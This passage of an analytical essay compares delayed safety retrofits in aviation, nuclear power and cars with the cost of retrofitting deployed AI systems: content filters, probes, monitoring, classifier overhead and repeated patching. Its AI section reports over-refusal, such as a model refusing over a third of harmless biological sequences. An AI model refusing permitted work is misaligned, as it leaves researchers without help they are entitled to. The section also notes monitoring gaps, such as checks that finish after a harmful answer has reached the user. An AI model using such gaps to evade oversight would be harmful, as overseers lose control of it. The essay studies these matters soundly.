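In aviation, a cheaper design changed the assessment of whether a safety retrofit was worth its cost. On 17 July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in the centre wing tank. In December 1996 it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, to consider inerting, or replacing some of the air in a fuel tank with nitrogen so that the vapour cannot burn. Some military aircraft already used inerting.

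The FAA asked advisory groups made up largely of industry representatives whether to require fuel-tank inerting. The first group, in 1998, advised that inerting was not practical at a reasonable cost. The second, in 2001, examined several designs, estimated their cost at roughly $10 billion to $20 billion and again advised against a requirement. On those figures, inerting seemed much like positive train control (PTC) in that it would work but cost many times more than its benefits were worth.

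FAA engineers then questioned the specification. Military systems reduced the oxygen in a tank to about 9%, partly to protect it from enemy fire. Tests showed that about 12% was low enough to protect an airliner's tank near the ground. The engineers also found that air from the aircraft's engines had enough pressure to pass through a membrane that separates out nitrogen, so the system did not need heavy compressors. The system would protect only the most vulnerable tanks. By the end of 2003, the engineers had tested a prototype in flight.

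In July 2008 the FAA required protection for these tanks on new airliners and on many passenger aircraft already in service, and allowed about nine years for the retrofit. It estimated the cost at $92,000 to $311,000 per aircraft and about $1 billion in total. The 2001 and 2008 totals cover different aircraft, tanks and periods, so the cost did not necessarily fall tenfold. But the new design removed some of the heaviest and most expensive equipment, and an objection that had seemed decisive in 2001 no longer ruled out a retrofit.

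The price fell because engineers at the regulator worked out how little protection would be enough and then built a system to provide it, not simply because time passed. Airlines had no reason to look for a cheaper way to provide that protection, because no rule required it.

### What studies of many regulations have found

These cases could be unusual, so larger samples are useful. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson compared forecasts with later assessments for 28 regulations, most of them American environmental and workplace safety rules. They counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 25% of the later figure. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

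Total costs came in below forecast largely because the rules achieved less than expected. Sometimes there was less pollution or danger to remove than officials had thought, and sometimes firms did not fully comply. In those cases the benefits were probably overestimated too. Forecasts of unit costs, such as the cost of each ton of pollution removed, were about as likely to be too low as too high, so the low totals are weaker evidence than they seem that industry and regulators exaggerate the cost of safety. Unit costs were consistently below forecast only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let firms choose the cheapest method.

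Later reviews reached similar conclusions. In 2005 the White House Office of Management and Budget examined 47 federal rules and concluded that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more often. Harrington returned to the question in 2006 with a larger sample and found no clear bias in the ratio of benefits to costs. All these reviews cover only rules that someone had chosen to study afterwards, and few of those rules resemble a national retrofit involving dozens of companies.

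PTC fits only part of the pattern. The mileage covered by the mandate fell from about 70,000 to 57,536, but the cost per mile rose so much that the total cost more than doubled. The mandate also gave railroads little of the freedom that made incentive-based rules cheaper than expected, because their systems had to work with one another by a fixed date.

The retrospective studies are weak evidence that a retrofit will become cheaper if everyone waits, though they are sometimes used to argue this. They measure what happened after a rule took effect, when firms had a reason to look for savings. Anyone who claims that waiting will reduce the cost needs to identify which part will become cheaper and who is working on it.

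## Whether stronger regulators and simpler fixes shorten the delay

Train protection was delayed partly because it was expensive, dozens of companies had to install it together, and regulators had to show that it was worth the money. These causes are hard to separate using rail alone, but easier to separate using cases from other industries where some of them were absent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, is not allowed to consider cost when it thinks basic safety is at stake. The cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, the ignition switch in General Motors' small cars and the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX each needed a fairly simple repair from one manufacturer, so the split incentives that held back positive train control (PTC) hardly arose.

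### How the nuclear backfit rule works

The NRC calls a safety retrofit a backfit. eCFR's *Backfitting*, the current text of the rule (10 CFR 50.109), defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design or procedures that results from a new requirement, or a new interpretation of an old one, after the plant has its licence. Before ordering a backfit, the NRC must normally find that it would bring a "substantial increase" in protection that justifies the direct and indirect costs, including the loss of electricity while the plant is shut for the work.

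The cost test does not apply if a plant needs the change to comply with its licence or existing rules, or to give the public "adequate protection". The NRC must order any change needed for adequate protection, and it can raise its standard of what is adequate. Cost may then influence only the choice between ways of meeting the standard.

British law, under *Edwards*, weighs cost against every risk but gives safety more weight. Under the American nuclear rule, the NRC ignores cost up to a certain level of protection and counts it fully above that level. Whether cost counts therefore depends on whether the NRC classifies a measure as adequate protection or as an improvement on it.

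### Filtered vents after Fukushima

The sealed containment around a Mark I or Mark II boiling-water reactor is relatively small, so steam and hydrogen from a melting core could burst it. Operators can open a vent to lower the pressure, but once the core has melted, the vent also releases radioactive material. A filter would catch most of that material. A federal study identified the weakness of Mark I containments by 1975. A later federal study estimated that the containment at the plant it examined would fail in about three-quarters of accidents that damaged the core.

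In March 2011 three reactors at Fukushima melted down after a tsunami cut off their power, and the operators had trouble opening the vents. A year later the NRC ordered the owners of 31 American reactors to install more reliable vents. Because these would help prevent core damage, the agency treated them as necessary for adequate protection and did not apply the cost test.

The NRC treated filters differently. Its November 2012 *Evaluation of Options* argued that evacuation or shelter could keep people near a plant safe, and that a filter would mainly limit land contamination and the small radiation doses people would receive after returning home. The NRC did not consider economic damage when deciding what protection was adequate, so its staff used a cost-benefit analysis to compare a filtered vent with a cheaper, unfiltered one that could withstand a severe accident.

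| Per reactor, 3% discount rate | Stronger vent, no filter | Vent with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | $0.15m | $0.29m |
| Workers' health | $0.01m | $0.02m |
| Property outside the plant | $0.35m | $0.60m |
| Property at the plant | $0.27m | $0.43m |
| Total benefits | $0.78m | $1.34m |
| Total costs | $2.03m | $16.13m |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Ratio if accidents are ten times as likely | 3.8 | 0.83 |

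The ratio for filters is slightly lower than the 0.12 for British automatic train protection (ATP). Filters for all 31 reactors would have cost the plant owners about $500 million, and some people outside the agency thought the true cost could be two or three times as high.

The benefits are small because the staff assumed only one core-damage accident in every 50,000 years of reactor operation. On that assumption, the chance of such an accident at any of the 31 reactors in their remaining 25 years was about 1.5%. Filters would have broken even at about one accident in 4,000 years of operation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 14,500 years, and five had melted down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, about one every 2,900 years, filters would have been worth their cost. The average is crude, since it includes a Soviet design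 unlike any American reactor and a site exposed to tsunamis. But it makes filters a much closer decision than PTC, where analysts could count past accidents instead of modelling hypothetical ones.

The severity of an accident was just as uncertain. In one of the staff's main simulations, damage outside the plant came to $850 million, while in a deliberately pessimistic one it reached $33 billion. Using the pessimistic figures for property and public health raises a filter's benefits to nearly $15 million per reactor, still slightly less than its cost.

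The NRC staff recommended filters anyway. They cited the uncertainty of their own estimates, the likelihood that a containment would fail once the core had melted, and the practice of other countries. In slides for the commissioners, they counted 44 boiling-water reactors abroad, of which 13 had working filters and another 25 were due to get them.

In March 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters. According to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, supported the staff's recommendation. The NRC announced that it would require vents able to withstand a severe accident. Its staff would spend a year studying filters and alternatives, and a final rule was due by March 2017.

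By 2015 the staff had changed their minds and wanted a rule that covered vents and pumping water onto melted fuel, but not filters. Satorius (2015) told the commissioners in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction for Mark I and* that more detailed work had lowered the estimated risk of core damage and shown that the water would protect the containment in many accidents, with or without a filter. The risk of fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of the NRC's limit. In August the commissioners voted 3–1 against writing any rule, though the order for stronger vents remained in force. Senator Edward Markey complained in a statement from his office (2015) that the agency would not even ask for public comment.

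The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, welcomed the vote. In *NRC Vote Eliminates Need for External Containment Filters* (2015), it argued that water inside the containment could trap radioactive material as effectively as an external filter, which is itself a tank of water. As with fuel-tank inerting, engineers had found a cheaper way to get much of the protection. The nuclear industry had a reason to look for one because its plants had to comply with the order for stronger vents.

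### A prompt retrofit in Sweden

Sweden ordered the same kind of filter thirty years before Fukushima. A government committee proposed measures to limit releases in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1981 the government made filtered vents a condition of the operating licences for the two reactors at Barsebäck, near Malmö and Copenhagen. The Swedish Ministry of Industry's *Stipulations for continued permission pursuant to article 2 of the Nuclear Energy* (1981) set a deadline of the end of 1985 for a system nobody had built before, and allowed inspectors to extend it to September 1986. If the vent opened in a severe accident, the containment and filter together had to retain at least 99.9% of the core's radioactive material, apart from noble gases.

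The minister responsible called the risk of a large release "already extremely small" and wanted the filter even if it cost the owner a considerable amount relative to the reduction in risk. He did not argue that it would pass a cost-benefit test. *The Filtered Venting System Under Construction at Barsebäck* (Persson, 1985) describes the filter as the owner, Sydkraft, was building it in August 1985. Sydkraft put it into service later that year.

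The Swedish government could act quickly partly because it dealt with only two reactors and one owner. It let the country's other nuclear plants wait to learn from Barsebäck, but it wanted a decision in time for them to make changes before 1989. It also did not have to show that the filter was worth the money. France, Germany, Switzerland and Finland required filters too. In *Some answers to NRC questions on filtered containment venting systems*, an expert at PSI, a Swiss research institute, wrote that he knew of no European decision based on the kind of cost-effectiveness study done in the United States.

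The NRC had the power to do what Sweden did. Its commissioners could have redefined adequate protection to include preventing land contamination, and then ordered filters without a cost test, but they chose not to. The extra delay therefore came from a judgement about which harms justified ignoring cost, and that judgement was reasonable given the low estimated risk.

### The DC-10 cargo door

The rear cargo door of the DC-10 opened outwards, so the pressure inside the aircraft pushed against its latches in flight. A door blew off during tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to correct the problem.

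On 12 June 1972, an American Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door at about 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. The sudden loss of pressure in the hold made part of the cabin floor collapse. The crew landed the aircraft and nobody died. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report. American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA near Windsor* found that the latches had not engaged properly, and that the design allowed the door to look closed when it was not. A worker who pushed hard enough on the handle could bend the linkage inside, and this switched off the warning light in the cockpit.

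The NTSB asked the FAA to make it physically impossible to close the handle unless the locking pins were in place. The FAA's regional office had already begun preparing an airworthiness directive, a binding order to modify an aircraft. According to RealClearHistory's *Design Disaster That Doomed Turkish Air 981* (2019), the head of the FAA then spoke to the president of McDonnell Douglas's Douglas division, and they agreed that the directive was unnecessary. Time called the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" that let the company make the repair at its own pace.

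The company sent airlines service bulletins instead. McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), issued three weeks after the Windsor incident, explained how the door could falsely signal that it was locked. It told airlines to adjust the locking pins and add a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle. The bulletin listed compliance as "Recommended".

A cost argument appears in the papers of Convair, the subcontractor that built the DC-10's fuselage. In 1972 its engineer Dan Applegate warned his superiors that he expected aircraft to be lost during the DC-10's life unless the design changed. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that Convair's managers did not pass on the warning because they assumed McDonnell Douglas already knew about the problem. *Destination Disaster* (1976), a history by Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page, quotes a further reason, one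 superior's fear that if Convair raised the matter, McDonnell Douglas would hold it liable for the cost of the corrections.

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door after taking off from Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. The support plate was missing, although the FAA notes that McDonnell Douglas's records showed it as fitted. The company had finished building that aircraft about three months after issuing the bulletins.

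The FAA issued its first binding order on the door three days after the crash. A later version, FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975), required airlines to complete the 1972 modifications before an aircraft flew again. The NTSB objected that even these modifications did not fully meet its 1972 request. FAA's *AD 74-12-07* (1974) ordered further changes by 1 December.

A binding order in 1972 would probably have saved the Turkish aircraft. However, McDonnell Douglas had recorded the work as done when it was not, so an order would have helped only if it had led somebody to check. A stronger design would have been safer because it would not have relied on a plate that could be left off. The company also fitted doors with a small window for checking the pins and a notice explaining the window. The baggage handler who closed the door in Paris could not read the notice, which was in English and Turkish.

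### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several similar cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. The board of General Motors (GM) hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He reported in 2014 that a GM engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although it did not meet the company's specification.

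GM opened an inquiry in November 2004 after complaints that Cobalts were stalling. It closed the inquiry in March 2005 without making a change, recording that the parts and tooling were too expensive, that every solution would take too long and that none offered an acceptable business case. According to internal emails from later that year, a better switch would cost about 90 cents per car, plus $400,000 for tooling. GM expected it to save 10 to 15 cents per car in warranty claims. Dealers received a bulletin suggesting that customers remove heavy items from their key rings.

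The only benefit GM counted was its own saving on repairs, so this was not a cost-benefit analysis of the kind used for ATP or filters. Engineers had classified stalling as an inconvenience, and for years they did not realise that it left the airbags off. The engineer who had approved the original switch authorised a stronger one in 2006 but kept the old part number, which made it much harder for investigators to see why newer cars behaved differently. GM had fixed the problem in new cars but left the old switch in cars it had already sold.

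The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, could have ordered a recall. Its staff considered a formal investigation of the airbags in 2007 and reviewed the evidence again in 2010, but each time decided the data did not show a trend. GM began a recall in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

Putting the better switch in all 2.6 million cars when they were built would have cost less than $3 million, or about $22,000 for each of those deaths. Recalling cars already on the road costs more, but even at an assumed $100 per car, the total would have been $260 million, or about $2.1 million per death. That is well below the $6 million per death that American rail officials used in 2009. The cost of preventing a death therefore does not justify GM's delay, though its managers in 2005 did not know how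 many people would die.

### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS, a flight-control program that Boeing had designed to rely on one sensor at a time, to push the nose down repeatedly. According to the House transportation committee's final report in 2020, Boeing had an early warning in 2012. A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic.

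Within nine days of the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, but not to the aircraft. Pilots were to recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moved the tail's stabiliser. Boeing began rewriting the software while airlines kept flying the MAX.

In December 2018 FAA specialists estimated that if nobody corrected the program, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet expected to reach some 4,800 aircraft. The House committee made their analysis public a year later. The forecast was terrible for an airliner, working out at one crash for every 320 aircraft over working lives of perhaps 30 to 45 years. But fewer than 400 were flying that winter, so on this estimate the chance of a crash in the next nineteen weeks was only about 1%.

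The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killed 157 people on 10 March 2019, nineteen weeks after the first. The pilots had used the switches described in the new instructions but could not move the stabiliser by hand at high speed.

The 1% estimate was probably far too low, though events that unlikely do sometimes happen. The MAX had already crashed once in its first seventeen months, and the fleet was much smaller for most of that time. Projecting that record forward would have given about a 50% chance of another crash before mid-March. One accident is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but it was a good reason to doubt a calculation that depended on how well pilots would respond.

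Cost had affected the original design more clearly than it affected this repair. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong incentive to keep MCAS out of pilots' courses. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing accepted that it should change the software and would pay for the work. Grounding the aircraft in the meantime would have been more expensive, for both Boeing and the airlines.

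The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than China, the European Union and many others. Boeing had expected to have the new software ready by April 2019, but the FAA did not approve the aircraft's return until November 2020, because closer examination led to further changes in the flight computers, wiring and training. Even a software fix can take two years if the regulator no longer trusts the original analysis.

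### What best explains the differences

| Case | First warning | Price of the repair | Who would have paid | Binding order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, United States | 1975 study | About $16m per reactor | Plant owners | None |
| Filters, Barsebäck | 1979 committee report | "Considerable" | Plant owner | 1981 |
| DC-10 door | 1970 test | Small | McDonnell Douglas or Convair | March 1974 |
| GM switch | 2002 approval below specification | About 90 cents in a new car | GM | None before GM's 2014 recall |
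| 737 MAX software | 2012 simulator test | Small per aircraft | Boeing | Manual 2018; software 2020 |

The price of a fix is a poor guide to how long people waited. GM took nine years to replace the cheapest part in the table, while Sydkraft installed an expensive and untried filter in four. Price does help show whether the delay was defensible, since the NRC had a serious argument for refusing filters and GM had none for keeping the switch.

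The regulators' formal powers explain little either, since each regulator could have ordered the repair. The DC-10 comes close to a controlled comparison. In June 1972 and March 1974, the FAA had the same powers over the same door, and the same companies would have had to pay for the same modifications. The FAA accepted an informal promise in 1972 but issued an order within three days of the Paris crash in 1974. The Windsor incident had already revealed how the door failed, so the agency acted in 1974 because 346 people had died and nobody could defend waiting any longer.

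Uncertainty about the risk mattered in every American case, but in different ways. GM's engineers did not connect stalling with the airbags. The FAA knew what was wrong with the MAX but misjudged how soon it would cause another crash. In the case of reactor filters, experts disagreed about how often to expect an accident that no American boiling-water reactor had suffered. Better information would probably have helped most at GM, where connecting two known facts would have shown that stalling was a safety defect and not just an inconvenience.

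In all of these cases, the cost fell on the owner or manufacturer, while passengers, drivers or neighbours faced most of the danger. Who pays therefore cannot explain the differences between the cases, but it may help explain why delay was so common. The clearest evidence comes from Convair, where managers had been told of a danger but had a reason to keep quiet because the company feared being billed for the repair.

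Manufacturers and regulators also used cheap substitutes that relied on people's vigilance. They gave baggage handlers a window to look through, drivers advice about key rings and pilots a procedure to remember. Such measures are quick and sometimes sensible as a stopgap, but in these cases they also made the remaining danger look smaller, which reduced the pressure to finish the real repair.

For rail, these cases weaken the idea that high cost and divided ownership are necessary for a long delay, though they do not show that either was unimportant. The closest railway equivalent to the GM switch is the missing speed control on a curve known to be dangerous, where the railroad could have acted alone and cheaply. A national PTC system is more like reactor filters.

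### The problem of choosing cases by their outcome

Historians know about the DC-10 memo, the GM inquiry and the FAA's risk estimate because people died and investigators went through the files. Other companies have certainly postponed repairs without anyone being hurt, but most of those decisions remain unpublished, so a collection of disasters cannot show how often delay is harmless.

Suppose manufacturers issue 1,000 bulletins marked "recommended", airlines are slow to act on 300 of them, and one of those delays leads to a crash. The chance of a crash from any one delay is then 1 in 300, which could still be much too high for an airliner. But an investigator who studied only the crash would find a neglected warning and might conclude that the risk of neglecting one is far higher.

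Choosing cases by outcome also hides prompt repairs. If the FAA had issued its directive in 1972 and the Turkish aircraft had landed safely, few people would now have heard of the DC-10's cargo door. Barsebäck's last reactor closed in 2005 without ever needing its filter. Anyone judging by results alone would call the filter a waste of money, as they might a lifetime of fire insurance.

The American decision on filters has not led to a disaster either, but that is also weak evidence. By the NRC staff's original estimate, the chance of a core-damage accident at the 31 reactors between 2013 and 2026 was below 1%, so both supporters and opponents of filters should have expected thirteen years without one.

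A fairer test would start from the warnings. Researchers could take every DC-10 bulletin from 1972, every GM engineering inquiry closed for business reasons in 2005, or every FAA risk assessment of an airliner in a given year, and record how long each repair took and whether anyone was hurt in the meantime. They would also need the price of each repair and the risk estimated at the time. They could then compare the delays that ended in deaths with the many that did not, and see whether anything known beforehand distinguished them.

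## What retrofitting a deployed AI system involves and what it costs

Railways, airlines and carmakers have to install safety retrofits one machine at a time. An AI developer can often change a system for all its users at once, because the system runs on servers the developer controls. The obstacles that delayed train protection may therefore matter much less for AI, at least for some systems and some changes.

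Most of these systems are large language models. They produce text, and sometimes commands for other software, in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Running the trained model, called inference, occupies expensive processors for as long as each answer takes. A safety measure that needs extra computing during inference therefore makes every use of the model more expensive.

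### Who controls the copies

A hosted model runs on its developer's or another provider's servers, so when the provider changes it, every user's next request goes to the changed version. A business that builds an application on somebody else's hosted model can change its own instructions and filters, but it usually cannot see the model's internal calculations or alter its weights.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a safer version later but cannot change or recall the copies that people already have, so a dangerous flaw in those copies would be permanent. longform.social's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents the permanence of a release as an advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for filtering harmful content, because the release "can never be withdrawn or rolled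 back".

Models embedded in cars, robots and other products fall in between. The manufacturer may be able to update every unit wirelessly, but the new software has to run on the processor already in each unit. If the fix needs a better sensor or a faster chip, the manufacturer has to physically recall the product. Nobody can count the copies of open-weight models in use, but embedded models have an installed base much like a railway's.

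### Six ways to change a system after release

| Change | Who can make it | How fast it reaches users | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | The developer, or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model | After training and testing; then at once if hosted | Data, computing, testing and the risk of new faults |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the model or the application | At once if hosted, when the filter is ready | Extra computing, delay and wrong refusals |
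| Instructions and permissions | The provider or the business using the model | Almost at once | Little money, but some lost usefulness |
| User access | The provider of a hosted model | Almost at once | Lost customers and identity checks |
| The surrounding application | The application's owner | With the next software release | Engineering and slower work for users |
| Hardware | Chip designers, data centres and product manufacturers | Only as owners buy or replace equipment | Design, manufacture and installation |

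Of these, only further training changes the model's tendencies. It is also the hardest to limit to one fault, because adjusting the weights to correct one kind of answer can make others worse.

Engineers can add a filter without changing the model. It is usually a second, smaller model that checks each request before the main model receives it, or each reply before the user sees it. Another kind of filter, called a probe, needs very little extra computing because it uses the intermediate numbers the main model calculates while producing its answer. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, point out that engineers have to train a new probe for each model, and that only somebody with access to the model's internals can use one. A business that rents its model from another company therefore cannot use the filter that needs the least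 computing.

Instructions and permissions matter most for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, email or a company's files. The provider can forbid a tool or require a check before each use. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) measured such a check on a laptop, where it typically added 67.6 milliseconds to each use of a tool. Nearly all of that time was spent starting a program and passing data to it, and the decision itself took less than about a millisecond. The check would add about 68 seconds to a job in which an agent used tools 1,000 times.

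Restricting access can be the quickest remedy for a hosted model, because the provider can close an account or limit a risky capability to customers whose identity it has checked. Application owners can also add safeguards, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent spends money. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) counts review procedures, staff incentives and purchasing practices as parts of an AI system too. By that definition, many useful retrofits don't change the model or its software.

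New hardware would take the longest to introduce, though it could make filters faster. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for Exstill, a start-up that has designed a chip for small models of this kind. They estimate that a filter would return a result in 0.70 milliseconds on this chip, compared with 26.8 milliseconds on a current Nvidia processor. Exstill has not yet manufactured the chip, and its circuits are built for one model architecture. Owners could load new weights, but a filter with a different architecture would need a different chip.

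### What filters cost

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the added expense, slower answers and lost ability that come with making a system safer. They reason that competing companies will probably accept a small tax without being forced, but that a large one gives each company a reason to skip the measure and undercut the others. Companies might therefore adopt a filter voluntarily if it adds 1% to the cost of running a model, but only under a mandate if it adds 25%.

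Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published both kinds of figure for the same kind of filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters, one for requests and one for replies, that increased inference computing by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, adds that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it would amount to about 19 extra refusals.

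A year later, Anthropic's announcement *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that the successor had a computing overhead of roughly 1% and wrongly refused 0.05% of harmless requests. The engineers first replaced the separate filters with one that evaluates each reply together with the request that prompted it, which raised computing by 50%. They then added a first screen that needs less computing, so that the combined filter had to run only on the exchanges that the screen flagged. Finally, they used probes for that screen. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the finished system needs one-fortieth of the computing that the combined filter needs on its own. The announcement does not make clear whether the 50% is relative to an unguarded model or to the earlier filters, but one-fortieth of the resulting overhead is about 1% in either case.

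Anthropic's researchers also changed their minds about the first version. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues wrote that an overhead of 23.7% still allowed practical deployment. In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* said that the same overhead and refusal rate had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. By then, the researchers had a system with much lower overhead to compare it with.

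The 1% figure is for traffic to one large model, Claude Opus 4.0. A separate filter of the same size adds a larger percentage to the cost of running a smaller model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the company's filters against biological weapons accounted for close to 5% of total inference costs for some models.

OpenAI has reported using more computing to cover a broader set of risks. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that works through a written policy before deciding whether to allow text, an image or a video. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing. If the rest was used to run the guarded models, safety reasoning added up to about 19% to the computing they needed. OpenAI reduces this by using small, fast filters to choose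 what Safety Reasoner examines. It also runs some checks in the background to avoid keeping users waiting, so a harmful answer may reach a user before the check is complete.

Savings on one filter do not necessarily reduce the total cost of safeguards, because developers keep finding more to check. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company was monitoring its new model for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what its developers or users intended. The monitoring covers all external use in which the model operates tools. It comes "with significant compute cost", though OpenAI gave no percentage.

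Delay is a smaller problem for people than for agents. On the Nvidia processor, four checks on a long answer would take 107 milliseconds altogether, which a reader would hardly notice, but an agent waits for a check at every step. Providers can reduce the number of checks by examining a reply in larger pieces, but then they have to hold back more of the reply or let the user see more of it unchecked.

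Wrong refusals are harder to judge from averages. A rate of 0.05% means that one harmless request in 2,000 is refused, but those refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly among users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models screened biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused no harmless sequences, but also no toxins. The test covered a sensitive field, and the refusals may have come from the models' training as well as from filters. Even so, safeguards that barely affect the average customer may make a model useless to some biologists.

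### A provider's yearly bill

Anthropic's accounts show roughly what these percentages mean in money. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That was 58% of revenue, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). At that rate, it would spend about $40 billion a year, on revenue of $68 billion. Sacra, an investment research firm, cautions that the computing figure covers more than serving customers' requests.

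Suppose a provider of about this size earns $68 billion a year, spends $20 billion of its computing budget on serving customers, and is deciding whether to add a filter to all of its traffic.

| | 23.7% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing, if the provider can buy it | $4.7bn a year | $0.2bn a year |
| Extra computing as a share of revenue | 7% | 0.3% |
| Fall in requests served, if it cannot buy more | 19% | 1% |
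| Revenue lost from those requests | $13bn a year | $0.7bn a year |

The last two rows apply instead of the first two when a provider has no spare processors, so every processor running a filter is unavailable to paying customers. Anthropic told investors it was in roughly this position, with more demand than its computing capacity could meet. The $13 billion loss is calculated at unchanged prices, but a provider with too many customers could recover part of it by raising prices.

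At the higher overhead, this one company would spend as much in three years as American railroads spent installing positive train control (PTC), about $14 billion. At the lower overhead, that would take seventy years. Anthropic's engineers achieved most of that reduction in overhead in about twelve months. As with fuel-tank inerting, the saving came from working out how little equipment was needed. Anthropic also had a strong reason to look for savings, because it was already paying for its filters, which Manohararajah and Thangarasa note it put into service with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

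### Keeping a filter accurate

A filter needs updating as people's requests change and attackers learn what it misses. This usually means retraining it, which requires access to its weights, processors for training and enough examples of the new material. The retrained filter may perform worse on the old material.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tried to avoid most of that work. They attached probes to an existing filter. The probes use the filter's internal calculations to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the operator's own policy, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. If the estimated errors keep rising, the system raises an alarm, and the operator labels a sample of recent traffic and retrains the probes, which are tiny compared with the filter. The operator retrains the filter itself only if that fails.

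They tested this on Llama Guard 3, an open-weight filter from Meta, by adding ten categories of content that were not in the probes' training data. Retraining the probes on a limited number of labelled examples restored the earlier standard in 79 of 100 trials, and using as many examples as the data allowed raised that to 87. Upkeep can therefore be fairly cheap most of the time, but 13 to 21 of the 100 trials still needed the expensive remedy.

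The detection results are less comforting. In a separate test, Sandoval and Topcu gradually increased the share of new content in the traffic. The alarm went off in every run, but typically only once new content made up 11.5% of the traffic. Such an alarm would suit an operator worried about a popular new kind of abuse, but it would be of little use against one person seeking help with a serious crime among millions of ordinary requests, since a single user cannot noticeably change the average.

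### The argument against endless patching

Even if each correction is quick, there may be too many to make. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that developers of deployed systems rely too heavily on correcting failures after they happen. Each correction involves investigating and reproducing the failure, collecting and labelling data, retraining, testing and reviewing the release. People do most of this work, so faster computers help only a little.

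Chang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving system that was involved in a fatal crash into a parked fire engine in 2023 and a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus in 2025. They think the developer had taught the system about fire engines but not the general rule about service vehicles stopped in traffic with people nearby. They infer this from the absence of further reported fire-engine crashes, which is weak evidence about what the developer did.

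Their mathematical argument does not depend on that case. Suppose a system has *M* hidden faults, each triggered by a different situation, and that one of those situations comes up at random in each round of use. If it reveals a fault, the developer corrects it with probability *p*. The expected number of rounds needed to remove every fault is

(*M* / *p*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M*).

If a system has 1,000 faults and the developer has an 80% chance of correcting each one that appears, correcting them all takes about 9,400 rounds. The first 500 faults take about 870 rounds, while the last one takes 1,250 because the developer has to wait for one particular situation out of 1,000 to come up.

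Now suppose that the 1,000 faults fall into 50 groups, each with a common cause, and that the developer tries to correct a whole group whenever one member appears. The same formula applies, with 50 in place of 1,000. Even if the broader correction works 40% of the time, the developer needs only about 560 rounds.

Correcting faults by group saves almost nothing when the faults have little in common, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also assumes that a correction never causes a new fault and that every situation is equally likely. In practice the common failures appear first, so early patches do more good than the model implies, and the argument is not a reason to stop patching. It does show that a provider able to update its system every day could still take years to find the rare faults. Many of those faults may be tolerable in a chatbot in the meantime, but in a car each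 one may be discovered in a crash.

### Whether competition will cause delay

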